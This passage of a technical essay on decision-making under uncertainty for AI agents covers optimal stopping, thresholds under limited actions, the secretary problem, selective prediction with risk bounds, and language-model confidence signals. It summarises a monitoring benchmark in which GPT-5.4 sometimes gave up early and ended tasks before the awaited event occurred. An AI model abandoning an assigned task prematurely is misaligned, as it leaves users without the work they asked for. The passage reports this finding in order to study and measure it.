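Small agents often fail to do this. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and replaced some of their search results to simulate failures. The agents judged the results useless but kept searching. A stated stopping rule and a running count of useless results did not fix this, although Llama-3.1-8B partly followed the rule. Search-R1, trained by rewarding correct final answers, hadn't learned to stop either.

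The paper recommends that the software around the agent count the results the agent calls useless and enforce a limit. Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent that uses every available search and answers at the deadline may be right just as often as one that stops sooner. Larger models may do better, which developers can test by checking whether an agent becomes more likely to stop as useless results accumulate.

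The opportunity may also expire. Suppose the agent is 99% sure it has the right database, so deleting it today is worth 0.80 and waiting for the log is worth 0.99. If there is a 20% chance that the agent will no longer be able to delete it tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.79, and the agent should act now. With 97% confidence it should still wait, because deleting today is worth only 0.40. The less sure the agent is, the more risk of losing the opportunity it should accept.

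Finally, harm may build up while the agent waits. Disconnecting the server that may have ransomware loses 4 points if the server is healthy. Suppose a scan will give a certain answer in an hour, during which an infected server does 10 points of damage. If p is the probability of infection, the expected loss is 10p from waiting and 4(1 − p) from disconnecting now. Waiting is better only when p is below 4/14, or about 29%. The agent should therefore scan first if p is 10%, but if p is 50% it should disconnect the server before scanning, since it can reconnect a healthy machine.

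### When the probabilities are unknown

These calculations assume that the agent knows how reliable its checks are. Suppose it knows only that they are right between 60% and 80% of the time. At 60%, three checks that agree make the 2023 database only 77% likely to be the target, and starting to check at even odds is worthwhile only if each check deducts less than about 0.014 points. If each check deducts 0.1 points, an agent that plans for the worst case should therefore abstain immediately, even though it should start checking if the checks are actually 80% reliable.

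Economists call it ambiguity when the available information doesn't support a single probability. A common way to handle it is to judge each plan by the least favourable probability that seems possible. Alvarez and Christensen (2019) prove in *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity* that, under this approach, ambiguity makes waiting less valuable in their model and the best choice in fewer situations. Planning for the worst lowers the expected payoff from waiting, which depends on the uncertain future, but doesn't change the payoff from stopping now.

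That argument is weaker for deleting a database, because ambiguity also affects the payoff from acting now. Epstein and Ji study this kind of case. In their model, a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from a second urn with more balls of one colour, though the person doesn't know which. Before betting, the person can pay to watch a noisy signal about the second urn.

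Epstein and Ji find that a little ambiguity makes the person watch for longer, while a little more can make them refuse to watch at all. In their numerical example, the person watches the signal if the probability that the second urn leans red could be anywhere between 48% and 52%, but bets on the known urn immediately if the range is 47.5% to 52.5%. A short look is of little use because, in the worst case, the signal is less informative and it takes stronger evidence to make the second urn attractive. The extra watching in this example is very slight, since their formula gives an average of about 0.61 units of time with either no ambiguity or the narrower range.

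Choosing the known urn corresponds to abstaining, so ambiguity leads this person to a safe choice. Epstein and Ji also apply the worst-case approach to Wald's problem, which has no safe choice because the investigator has to accept one of two hypotheses. If both errors are equally bad, it can be best to stop even when gathering more evidence would be best under each single probability in the range. Ambiguity can therefore make an agent commit sooner if it isn't allowed to abstain.

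Planning for the worst also depends heavily on how wide a range of accuracy the agent considers possible for its checks. If it allows that they may be no better than coin flips, it will never find one worth running. Its developers can narrow the range by recording how often each kind of check was right in past cases, which may help more than another check on the current case.

### Stopping a line of reasoning

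A language model can also stop working on a problem before it reaches an answer. Many models write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Long traces take computing time, and some contain an early error that the model never corrects. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, propose stopping a trace when the chance that it will end in a correct answer falls below the value of a fallback, such as passing the problem to a stronger model.

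To estimate that chance, they trained a small network on a model's internal activity during finished traces, each labelled by whether its final answer was right. The network makes a new estimate at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researchers compared this with methods that decide from the question alone or at one fixed point in the trace.

The difference was largest on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the remaining answers right with the new rule and 34% with the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91% with the new rule, compared with 75% for the best alternative. On average, the rule stopped traces before their halfway point. It saved fewer tokens than deciding before the first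 step, but at 90% abstention it saved 92% to 95% as many.

The rule can also stop too early, because it compares the fallback only with the chance of success if the model carries on to the end. It ignores the option of continuing for a while and then stopping. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.30 and a trace has a 25% chance of success. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that the model is about to correct its mistake, which would raise its chance of success to 85%, and that otherwise the chance falls to 5%. The rule stops the trace immediately, which is worth 0.30. Waiting to find out is worth 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.44, because the fallback is still available if the trace doesn't recover.

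Davidov and colleagues call the difference of about 0.14 the expected recovery surplus. In general, it is the average amount by which traces that the rule has stopped would later have exceeded the value of the fallback. They prove that the rule is never worse than letting every trace finish and always answering. Compared with deciding at a fixed later point, the rule loses at most this surplus, and it loses nothing if poor traces never recover by that point.

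Davidov and colleagues' proofs assume that the estimates are exact, and the payoff doesn't count the tokens used. If token use didn't matter, letting every trace finish and then deciding whether to use the answer would be at least as good as stopping early. The case for stopping early therefore depends on how much computing time it saves and how rarely poor traces recover. The rule did well in these experiments, but they tested small models, and stopping early may do more harm with a model that is better at finding its own mistakes.

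### Agents that have to watch and wait

An agent may not be good at waiting, even when waiting is clearly right. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock trading site. In a typical task, the agent watches a share price and tells the user when it reaches $500. Some tasks also require it to open messages or apply for a job. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the event the agent is waiting for never happens, and it passes only if it is still watching at the end.

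Unlike in the database example, the agent in these tasks knows what it is looking for, but the tasks still test whether it can keep a case open without acting too soon or spending too much. The researchers gave agents one of two tools. One paused the agent for a set time before it looked at the page again. The other checked the page every second and called the model only when something had changed. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested.

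| GPT-5.4 | Timed pause | Watching for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Median price per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Tasks completed, up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median price per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time, up to 40 minutes | 38.9 seconds | 54.8 seconds |

With the timed pause, agents often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or didn't sleep at all. Each look at the page required another call to the model, so long waits took many calls. The second tool made c in the Bellman equation much smaller. The agent reacted about 16 seconds later in the longer test, which hardly matters for most messages but could matter for a share price.

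GPT-5.4 also gave up too early. When the event never happened, it passed 95% of the tasks with the second tool but only 70% with the timed pause. In some failed runs it reported that it hadn't found the message it was waiting for and ended the task anyway. Most of its failures with the timed pause in the 40-minute test came from stopping before the event, apparently because it assumed that an event that hadn't happened yet wasn't going to happen.

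But the second tool did worse than the timed pause on tasks that required the agent to act as well as watch. GPT-5.4 completed 50% of them with the tool and 60% with the pause. A tool that watches one page may miss a message that appears only after the agent opens another page, so developers need to choose a tool that suits where the evidence will appear.

Maldaner and colleagues scheduled the events artificially, so an agent couldn't learn how often a real inbox or share price changes and plan its checks around that. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, the post that announced the test, adds that the tasks don't yet include opportunities that disappear quickly, such as the chance to buy a share during a brief fall in price. In the current tasks, an agent that notices the event a minute late can still succeed.

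## Passing over a case to wait for a clearer one

Some agents, unlike one that checks a single pair of databases, face a stream of cases and can act on only a few. Such an agent may have reason to pass over a case that would be worth acting on if it were the only one.

Suppose an agent looks for fraudulent sellers on an online marketplace. Reports about sellers arrive through the day, but the agent can suspend only one seller a day, because the company has one employee to hear appeals. The agent has to decide on each report before the next one arrives, and it can't go back to earlier reports. Suspending a fraudster is worth +1, suspending an honest seller is worth −1, and leaving a seller alone is worth 0.

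An agent can suspend only one seller a day, and the day's first report concerns a seller who is 70% likely to be a fraudster. Without the limit, the agent should suspend this seller, because 70% is above the 50% threshold and the suspension is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40. But the agent could then do nothing about a seller reported that afternoon who is 95% likely to be a fraudster. It should therefore subtract the value of keeping the suspension for later from the 0.40.

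### Deriving the falling threshold

Let p be the probability that a reported seller is a fraudster, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. (A p near 0 is clear too, but it is a clear case for leaving the seller alone.) Suspending the seller is worth 2p − 1 on average. If vₖ is the average value of an unused suspension with k reports still to come, the agent should suspend the seller when 2p − 1 > vₖ. Its threshold is therefore

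tₖ = (1 + vₖ) / 2.

The agent can work backwards from the end of the day. After the last report, an unused suspension is worth nothing, so v₀ is 0 and t₀ is 0.5. With one report to come, its p has an even chance of being above 0.5. If it is, p averages 0.75 and the suspension is worth 0.5 on average, so v₁ is 0.25 and t₁ is 0.625.

The general step has the same form. When the next report arrives, the agent either acts on it or keeps the suspension, whichever is worth more, so tₖ₊₁ is the average of the larger of p and tₖ. With probability tₖ, p falls below the threshold and the larger number is tₖ. Otherwise it is p, which then averages (1 + tₖ)/2. Adding the two parts gives

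tₖ₊₁ = tₖ × tₖ + (1 − tₖ)(1 + tₖ)/2 = (1 + tₖ²) / 2.

So the threshold is 0.5 on the last report, 0.625 with one report still to come, 0.695 with two and 0.742 with three. The agent should pass over the 70% seller if three more reports are coming, but suspend the same seller if only two are.

The mathematician Leo Moser posed a version of this problem in 1956. A player draws random numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and must keep one. *A Stopping Game on Zero-Sum Sequences* (Dumitrescu and Sagdeev, 2024) gives the same recursion for the player's expected result. Moser's player must accept the last number, but the agent may end the day without suspending anyone. Suspending no one is worth 0, the same as suspending a random seller, so this option works like one extra draw and puts the agent's thresholds one step ahead of the player's.

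Over a day with ten reports, an agent that suspends the first seller above 50% scores about 0.50 on average, and a quarter of the sellers it suspends are honest. With the falling threshold, it scores 0.74 and 11% of the sellers it suspends are honest, but on about 5% of days it suspends no one.

An agent that could see all ten reports before choosing would score about 0.82. So if the reports can wait until evening, the agent should collect them and suspend the most likely fraudster. It doesn't need a falling threshold. Software agents can often keep a queue like this. The threshold is for cases that expire, such as a shipment that leaves the warehouse unless someone inspects it now.

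In a long stream, the agent can be very selective. Bounds in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) put the threshold at roughly 1 − 2/k when the number of reports to come, k, is large, or about 98% with a hundred to come. Under the best rule, the agent acts a third of the way through the stream on average, but a quarter of the time it reaches the halfway point without having acted. Someone who looked only at those days might think it was stuck.

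Other payoffs change the threshold on the last case but not the recursion that gives each earlier threshold from the next one. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold on the last case is L/(G + L), as for any single case. With the database payoffs of +1 and −19, the threshold is 95% on the last case and only 96% with ten cases to come. When errors are that serious, few cases are clear enough to act on anyway, so the limit on actions raises the threshold only slightly.

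### Several actions to allot

Most limits allow more than one action. Cyrus Derman, Gerald Lieberman and Sheldon Ross solved the general problem, sequential stochastic assignment, in 1972. Jobs of varying value arrive one by one, and a manager must assign each to one of several workers of differing ability, who can each take only one job. The reward from each job is its value multiplied by the worker's ability. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) describes the best policy, which divides the range of job values into as many intervals as there are workers left and gives a job in the highest interval to the most able worker. The boundaries depend on what jobs are likely to arrive, but not on how able the workers are.

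An agent that can make two suspensions across four reports is like a manager with two workers of ability 1 and two of ability 0. Giving a report to a worker of ability 0 means passing it over. The table shows the resulting thresholds.

| Reports still to come | One suspension left | Two suspensions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 69.5% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 60.7% |
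| 9 | 86.1% | 77.8% |

With two suspensions left and one report to come, the agent has enough suspensions for every report, so it should treat the current one as if it were the only one. Once it uses a suspension, the column to the left applies and the agent becomes more selective.

The same calculation shows how much extra capacity is worth. On a day with four reports, the first suspension is worth 0.55 points, a second adds 0.30, a third 0.12 and a fourth less than 0.03. Hiring a second employee to hear appeals is better than making the agent more selective if that employee costs the company less than 0.30 points a day.

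When there are many cases and the agent can act on a fixed share of them, the threshold for acting settles at the percentile that matches that share. Albright and Derman showed this, and *Phase transition in a sequential assignment problem on graphs* (2015) restates their result. An agent that can inspect 100 of 1,000 shipments should inspect those in the clearest 10%, provided that each is worth inspecting on its own. It needs to change this threshold significantly only near the end, when it may have too many or too few inspections left.

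### When the agent knows only ranks

The best-known example is the secretary problem. An employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far but doesn't know how good applicants tend to be, and succeeds only by hiring the best of them all. When there are many applicants, the best rule is to reject the first 37% (1/e) and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. This succeeds about 37% of the time. It also fails badly about 37% of the time, because the best applicant was among those rejected at the start and no later applicant can qualify.

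The 37% rule suits few agents because it counts choosing the second-best case as a failure. An agent loses almost nothing by suspending a seller who is 96% likely to be a fraudster when another would have been 97%. In 2006, Neil Bearden analysed an employer who knows only whether each applicant is the best so far, and whose payoff is the value of the applicant chosen. He showed that if values are spread evenly, the employer should reject about the first √n of n applicants, which is 10 out of 100 rather than 37.

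The rule also ignores any knowledge of how the values are distributed. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) calculates that this knowledge raises the best possible chance of picking the top option from 41% to 62% with seven options, and from 39% to 60% with 15.

People can quickly learn when to stop and when to wait for a better option. Goldstein and colleagues had 6,537 people play 48,336 games in which they opened boxes of money and tried to stop at the largest amount. The players knew nothing about the amounts at first, but each player's boxes came from the same distribution in every game. By about the second game they won as often as the 37% rule allows, and with more practice they came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the maximum win rate. A simulated player with a perfect memory and the right percentile thresholds reached that maximum within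 seven games.

An agent with a log of past cases is in a similar position, so the secretary problem applies at most to its first days in a new job. After that, it should use the falling threshold if it has one action, or sequential assignment if it has several. Both methods require probabilities that are accurate and comparable between cases, whereas the secretary problem requires only that the agent can rank the cases.

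### When nobody knows how many cases will come

The thresholds so far depend on knowing how many cases are still to come. Goldenshluger and colleagues prove that an agent that knows only the probability of each possible number can use the same method. It multiplies the value of each case by the probability that the stream lasts long enough for that case to arrive, then proceeds as if the number were fixed.

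Suppose there is always a 20% chance that the current report is the last one. The value v of an unused suspension is then the same after every report, and it satisfies

v = 0.8 × [v + (1 − v)²/4].

The expression in square brackets is the average value of having the suspension when a report arrives. The solution is v = 0.38, which gives a constant threshold of about 69%. The threshold fell in the original example because a known deadline was approaching. Without a deadline, the agent has no reason to lower its threshold as the day goes on.

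Uncertainty about the number of applicants does more harm in the secretary problem. If every number up to some large maximum is equally likely, the best chance of success falls from 37% to 27%, according to Goldenshluger and colleagues. For some other distributions, the best rule allows accepting an applicant at one stage, requires rejecting everyone for a while, and then allows accepting one again.

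### Better forecasters wait longer

An agent that distinguishes well between cases has more to gain by passing. Suppose a weaker agent's probabilities are accurate but always fall between 25% and 75%. With three reports to come, its threshold is 62%, while the threshold for the agent whose probabilities range from 0% to 100% is 74%. The weaker agent should suspend the 70% seller because it will rarely see a better case, but the stronger agent should pass.

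Azar, Ban and Mansour (2016), in *When should an expert make a prediction?*, prove a similar result about forecasting. In their model, a public forecast of a quantity, such as a price on a known date, moves towards the true value as the date approaches. An expert has a more accurate private forecast and may publish a single prediction whenever they choose. The reward depends on how much this prediction improves on the public forecast. If the two forecasts happen to agree today, publishing adds little, so the expert should wait for them to diverge, even though the expert's advantage shrinks as the public learns more.

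The best policy is to publish when the gap between the forecasts reaches a threshold proportional to the square root of the expert's quality. Quality is the share of the public's uncertainty that the expert doesn't have. At any given time, an expert with a quality of 81% should wait for a gap three times as large as an expert with a quality of 9%. Better experts can expect larger gaps later, so they give up more by publishing early.

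This is a theorem about ideal experts who can make only one prediction on one question, not an observation of real forecasters. The expert also chooses when to predict, not which case to predict, but the reasoning about a scarce action is the same.

An agent that acts late and is usually right may have good judgement or just easier cases. The same problem arises in forecasting tournaments, which often use the Brier score, the average of a forecaster's squared errors. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues point out in *Individual foresight* (2025) that the usual version counts only from the forecaster's first prediction, so people can improve their scores by starting late, when the question has become easier. They analysed a four-year tournament with 9,694 forecasters. Probability training and teamwork were associated with slightly better Brier scores, but not with better scores under rules that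 took timing into account. The tournament's top forecasters did well under every rule, so late starts can't explain their success.

### When passing is a mistake

Passing makes sense only if acting now uses up something the agent will need later. If the company could handle any number of appeals, every seller above 50% would be worth suspending. An agent that kept the 74% threshold for every report would then give up nearly a quarter of the available points. Developers may introduce this mistake by telling an agent to "save" its actions for clear cases when nothing limits how many actions it can take.

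Later reports may also be less clear than earlier ones, perhaps because fraudsters learn what gives them away or because the clearest reports come in first thing in the morning. Suppose each later seller's probability of being a fraudster is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 80%. With three reports to come, the threshold falls from 74% to 62%, and the agent should suspend the 70% seller after all. The method of Goldenshluger and colleagues allows each case to have its own distribution, but the agent has to know that the stream is changing. If it relies on last month's log, it will keep waiting for clear cases that no longer come.

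Passing over a case may allow further harm. Suppose every fraudster who stays on the site takes 1 point from customers. Suspending a fraudster is then 2 points better than leaving them alone, and the threshold on the last report falls from 50% to 33%. But with three reports to come, it falls only from 74% to 71%, because using a suspension now may mean leaving a later fraudster on the site. When every fraudster does equal harm, the harm is mainly a reason to give the agent more suspensions.

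Passing over a case to wait for a clearer one can be a mistake when the harm varies from case to case. If a server may have ransomware, disconnecting a different server tomorrow won't save the files on this one. Stopping a seller who may be taking people's savings matters more than stopping one who sells fake phone cases, even if the evidence against the second seller is better. The agent should therefore compare what its action would achieve in each case, as well as how clear the cases are.

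### Hard cases that nobody handles

Passing can leave a whole class of cases untouched if clear cases differ in kind from ambiguous ones. Suppose crude fraudsters all copy the same fake listing, and the agent is 95% sure that they are fraudsters. Careful fraudsters build up months of honest sales first, and the agent is never more than 60% sure about them. If at least one crude fraudster turns up every day, the agent will never suspend a careful one. The single-day model can't show this, because it treats a passed case as finished and the next day's cases as a fresh start.

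Setting payoffs by how much damage each kind of fraudster does solves part of the problem. Suppose stopping a careful fraudster is worth 10 points, stopping a crude one is worth 1, and a wrongful suspension loses 1. Suspending a seller who is 60% likely to be a careful fraudster is then worth 5.6 points on average, compared with 0.9 for a seller who is 95% likely to be a crude one. But the company may not know that careful fraudsters do more damage if it has never caught one. The agent mostly learns whether it was right from the appeals of sellers it has suspended, so if it never suspends careful fraudsters, its estimates for them don't improve. Fraudsters who notice that the agent passes over ambiguous cases can make their own look ambiguous.

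Meanwhile the agent's record looks excellent, because it is right about 95% of the sellers it suspends. Scores for human forecasters have the same problem. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) note in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that the usual scores reflect people's forecasts but not which questions they chose to answer. The company would need to record which kinds of case the agent passes on, and how often, as well as how often it is right when it acts.

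Neglect is more troubling when the scarce action helps the person who receives it. If an agent gives one urgent appointment a day to the patient whose need is clearest, it will keep passing over people with short medical records or unusual symptoms, even though each decision may be reasonable on its own. It would help to raise a patient's priority each time the agent passes them over, or to send them to a doctor after this has happened a few times.

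The marketplace could instead reserve some of its suspensions for hard cases. Suppose that on one day in five the agent suspends a careful suspect who is 60% likely to be a fraudster, which is worth 0.20 at the original payoffs. If it receives ten ordinary reports on each of the other days, its average score falls from 0.74 to 0.63 a day. But the company stops some careful fraudsters and learns from the appeals whether the 60% estimate was right.

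## Measuring confidence and choosing a threshold from data

The thresholds so far work only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and often they aren't. A company can instead choose a threshold using past cases whose right answers it knows. It gives each case a confidence score, counts how often the agent would have been wrong above each possible threshold, and picks one that keeps errors rare enough. Researchers call this selective prediction. The score doesn't have to be a probability, but it should tend to be higher when the agent is right.

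### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose the company that owns the databases has 1,000 old deletion requests for which someone later confirmed the right target, none of which were used to train or adjust the agent. The company runs the agent on all of these held-out cases without letting it delete anything, then sorts them by the agent's confidence, from highest to lowest, and counts the errors.

| Cases the agent would act on | Coverage | Wrong | Observed risk | 95% upper bound on risk |
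|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 10% | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Top 200 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Top 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Top 600 | 60% | 15 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Top 800 | 80% | 48 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the formal definitions. Let f(X) be the agent's choice on case X and Y the right choice. Let g(X) be 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it holds, and let ℓ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

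coverage Φ = E[g(X)] and selective risk R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / Φ.

For the top 400 cases, Φ is 0.4 and R is 0.004/0.4, or 1%. Plotting R against Φ for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The company has to pick one point on the curve to operate at.

The company could pick the point with the highest total payoff. If a right deletion scores +1 and a wrong one −19, acting on the top 400 cases scores 396 − 76, or 320. Acting on the top 600 scores only 300, because the extra 200 cases include 11 errors. Their error rate is 5.5%, above the 5% at which deletions break even. The average risk across all 600 cases is still only 2.5%, so a company that only required average risk to stay below 5% would accept the extra 200 and lose 20 points on them.

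Or the company could set a limit on risk and take the highest coverage that satisfies it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer this because people often can't put meaningful numbers on the payoffs. The limit can't sensibly be zero, though. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that even when the data contain no noise, a simple kind of classifier may have to reject every case to be certain of making no errors.

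### How far to trust an observed error rate

Suppose the company will accept a risk of up to 3%. The agent was wrong on 4 of its top 400 cases, but another 400 might have contained 8 errors. The company therefore needs an upper bound on the true risk. The exact 95% bound is the error rate b at which 4 or fewer errors in 400 cases would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ (from j = 0 to 4) C(400, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)⁴⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05.

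C(400, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 400. The solution is about 2.3%, which is within the limit. Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler formula, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses to study selective risk. It would give a one-sided bound of about 7.1% here.

The bound depends only on the 400 cases on which the agent would act, so the other 600 don't tighten it. The top 200 cases have half the observed risk of the top 400 but the same upper bound, because there are fewer of them. Even an agent that makes no errors needs 99 cases to show that its risk is below 3%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

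The cases must also be independent. Four hundred actions from 40 long tasks are weaker evidence than 400 actions from separate tasks, because one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that its error margins for individual steps are too narrow because of this.

### Trying many thresholds

The 2.3% bound is valid if the company chose the threshold before it looked at the errors. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, it may pick one that did well only by chance.

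The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% chance of a wrong bound among all the thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each gets 0.05%, and the bound for the top 400 cases rises to about 3.9%. The agent no longer meets the 3% limit, although its results haven't changed.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of thresholds by searching in halves. Their algorithm tests a threshold in the middle of the sorted cases, moves to a looser one if the bound is below the limit and a stricter one if it isn't, and repeats. For 1,000 cases this takes ten steps, so each step gets 0.5%, and the bound for the top 400 is about 3.1%. They prove that

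Pr{R > b at any step} < δ,

where b is the bound at that step and δ is the total chance of error that the user allows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their image classifier was right about 94% of the time. With a 1% limit on risk and δ set to 0.1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those answers wrong.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. When some thresholds are likely to be safer than others, the company can decide on an order in advance, usually from strict to loose, and stop at the first threshold that fails. Each test can then use the full 5%. Starting at the top 200, the bounds are 2.3%, 2.3% and 3.8%, so the company stops at the third and uses the threshold for the top 400. Had it started at the top 100, the first bound would have been 4.7% and the search would have ended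 without a usable threshold.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes another valid method, which is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and calculate the bound on another. Suppose the company uses half of its cases for each step and sees 2 errors in 200 actions in the second half. The bound is about 3.1%, so this method also narrowly fails here. With several thousand cases, the difference between these methods would matter much less.

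### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods also use held-out cases to set a threshold. They work with any model and any confidence score, and they assume nothing about how the scores are distributed. They do assume that held-out and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference.

Their guarantees vary in strength. Some limit the chance that the chosen threshold has too high a risk, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's does. Others keep risk within the limit only on average, across all the held-out samples a company might have drawn. An average of 1% could mean a risk of 0.6% for nine companies out of ten and 4.6% for the tenth. Neither kind limits the risk of an individual deletion.

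Selective risk also poses a problem for conformal methods. Many conformal proofs require risk to move in only one direction as the threshold changes, but a stricter threshold can raise selective risk. In the table, moving from the top 200 cases to the top 100 doubles the observed risk. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) avoids this requirement, but its guarantee holds only on average and as the size of the held-out set approaches infinity. For a finite set, the paper recommends checking how often the method exceeds its risk limit across repeated splits of the data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) instead adds an explicit allowance for how the threshold was chosen.

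Such checks are worthwhile because a method can miss its stated limit in testing. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard conformal method on school science questions with three small models. The method was supposed to exceed a 10% error limit in no more than 5% of trials, but it did so in 9% to 11%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of held-out questions. But their procedure also picks the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and chance variation in the test questions could have pushed some trials over the limit.

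### Good ranking and good calibration

A badly calibrated score can still be useful for selective prediction if it ranks cases well. Suppose an agent reports 60% on cases that it gets right 99% of the time, and 50% on cases that it gets right 70% of the time. Using held-out data, the company would set the threshold at 60%, and the agent would act only on the more accurate group. Good calibration doesn't help without good ranking, as with the agent that answers "50%" for every pair of databases.

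Correcting the percentages therefore often does little for selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which cases rank highest. The agent still acts on the same cases at any given coverage and makes the same errors.

Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a is accuracy on all cases and c is coverage, the perfect ranking gives an accuracy on the cases it acts on of 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The agent in the table is right on 90% of all cases, so with perfect ranking it could act on 900 without an error, but it makes 48 errors in its 800 highest-ranked cases.

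Temperature scaling is a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. In experiments with image classifiers, it improved calibration but barely reduced this gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because the average ranks the cases differently. Rounding scores into a few bands can make ranking worse by creating ties.

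Calibration still matters when the payoffs vary from case to case. If deleting one database is permanent and deleting another can be undone for two days, the agent needs a different threshold for each, and the formula for those thresholds requires real probabilities. The company can start with a score that ranks well and use held-out cases to convert it into probabilities.

### Four confidence signals

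A language model's confidence can come from several places:

- **Token probabilities.** The model assigns a probability to each token that it produces. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers often adjust for length.
- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is.
- **Agreement between samples.** The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of answers that agree.
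- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity, for example to predict whether its answer will be right.

These signals can differ for the same answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse.

Token probabilities require no extra calls to the model, but they partly reflect uncertainty about wording. Even when the model strongly favors one target, it may divide its probability between "delete the 2023 database" and "remove the database from 2023". Grouping sampled answers by meaning avoids this but requires several calls. A probe of the model's internal activity takes little compute once trained, but a company that rents a model from a provider usually can't access that activity.

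Stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, but it is unreliable in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage. On the same questions, probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60% to 80% of the time, while stated confidence did little better than chance.

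The way a model is asked for its confidence matters too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three responses from five small Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. The three responses barely correlated. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. When a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 2, they passed in 27% of those cases, although a model that is 90% sure should answer.

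Ghosh and colleagues also compared three signals on the same 842 questions. In the table below, resolution measures how well a signal separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, so higher is better. Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score, which reflects both resolution and calibration.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
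| Stated confidence | **0.0366** | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0500 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.0704 | **0.0637** | **0.1465** |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error of the three measures because, after correction, it stays close to 28%, the share of these questions the models answered correctly. Since it varies so little, it is the least useful measure for choosing when to act. Agreement is the least well calibrated, but it has twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it better separates the questions the models get right from those they get wrong.

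Probes may also be picking up something other than what the model knows. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, a classifier given only the question's words usually did as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where it worked. The probe may therefore have learned which topics are hard, which would make it less useful on new ones. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) found another limitation in a probe that separates questions a model can answer from those it can't. The two kinds overlap near the probe's dividing line, so a score close to the line is weak evidence of whether the model can answer.

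Other comparisons have found different signals to be best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with being right, but stated confidence had the better risk-coverage curve, and the sample was too small to settle which signal is better. The paper concludes that no signal it tested is reliable enough to use alone. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which signal looks better, even for identical answers.

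A company should therefore draw a risk-coverage curve for each signal on its own cases. It can also combine signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the ten digits a model might write as its confidence, weighting each by its probability, which gives a finer score than the one digit the model prints. Training can also improve the signals, but the company then has to choose the threshold again.

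### Confidence over a long task

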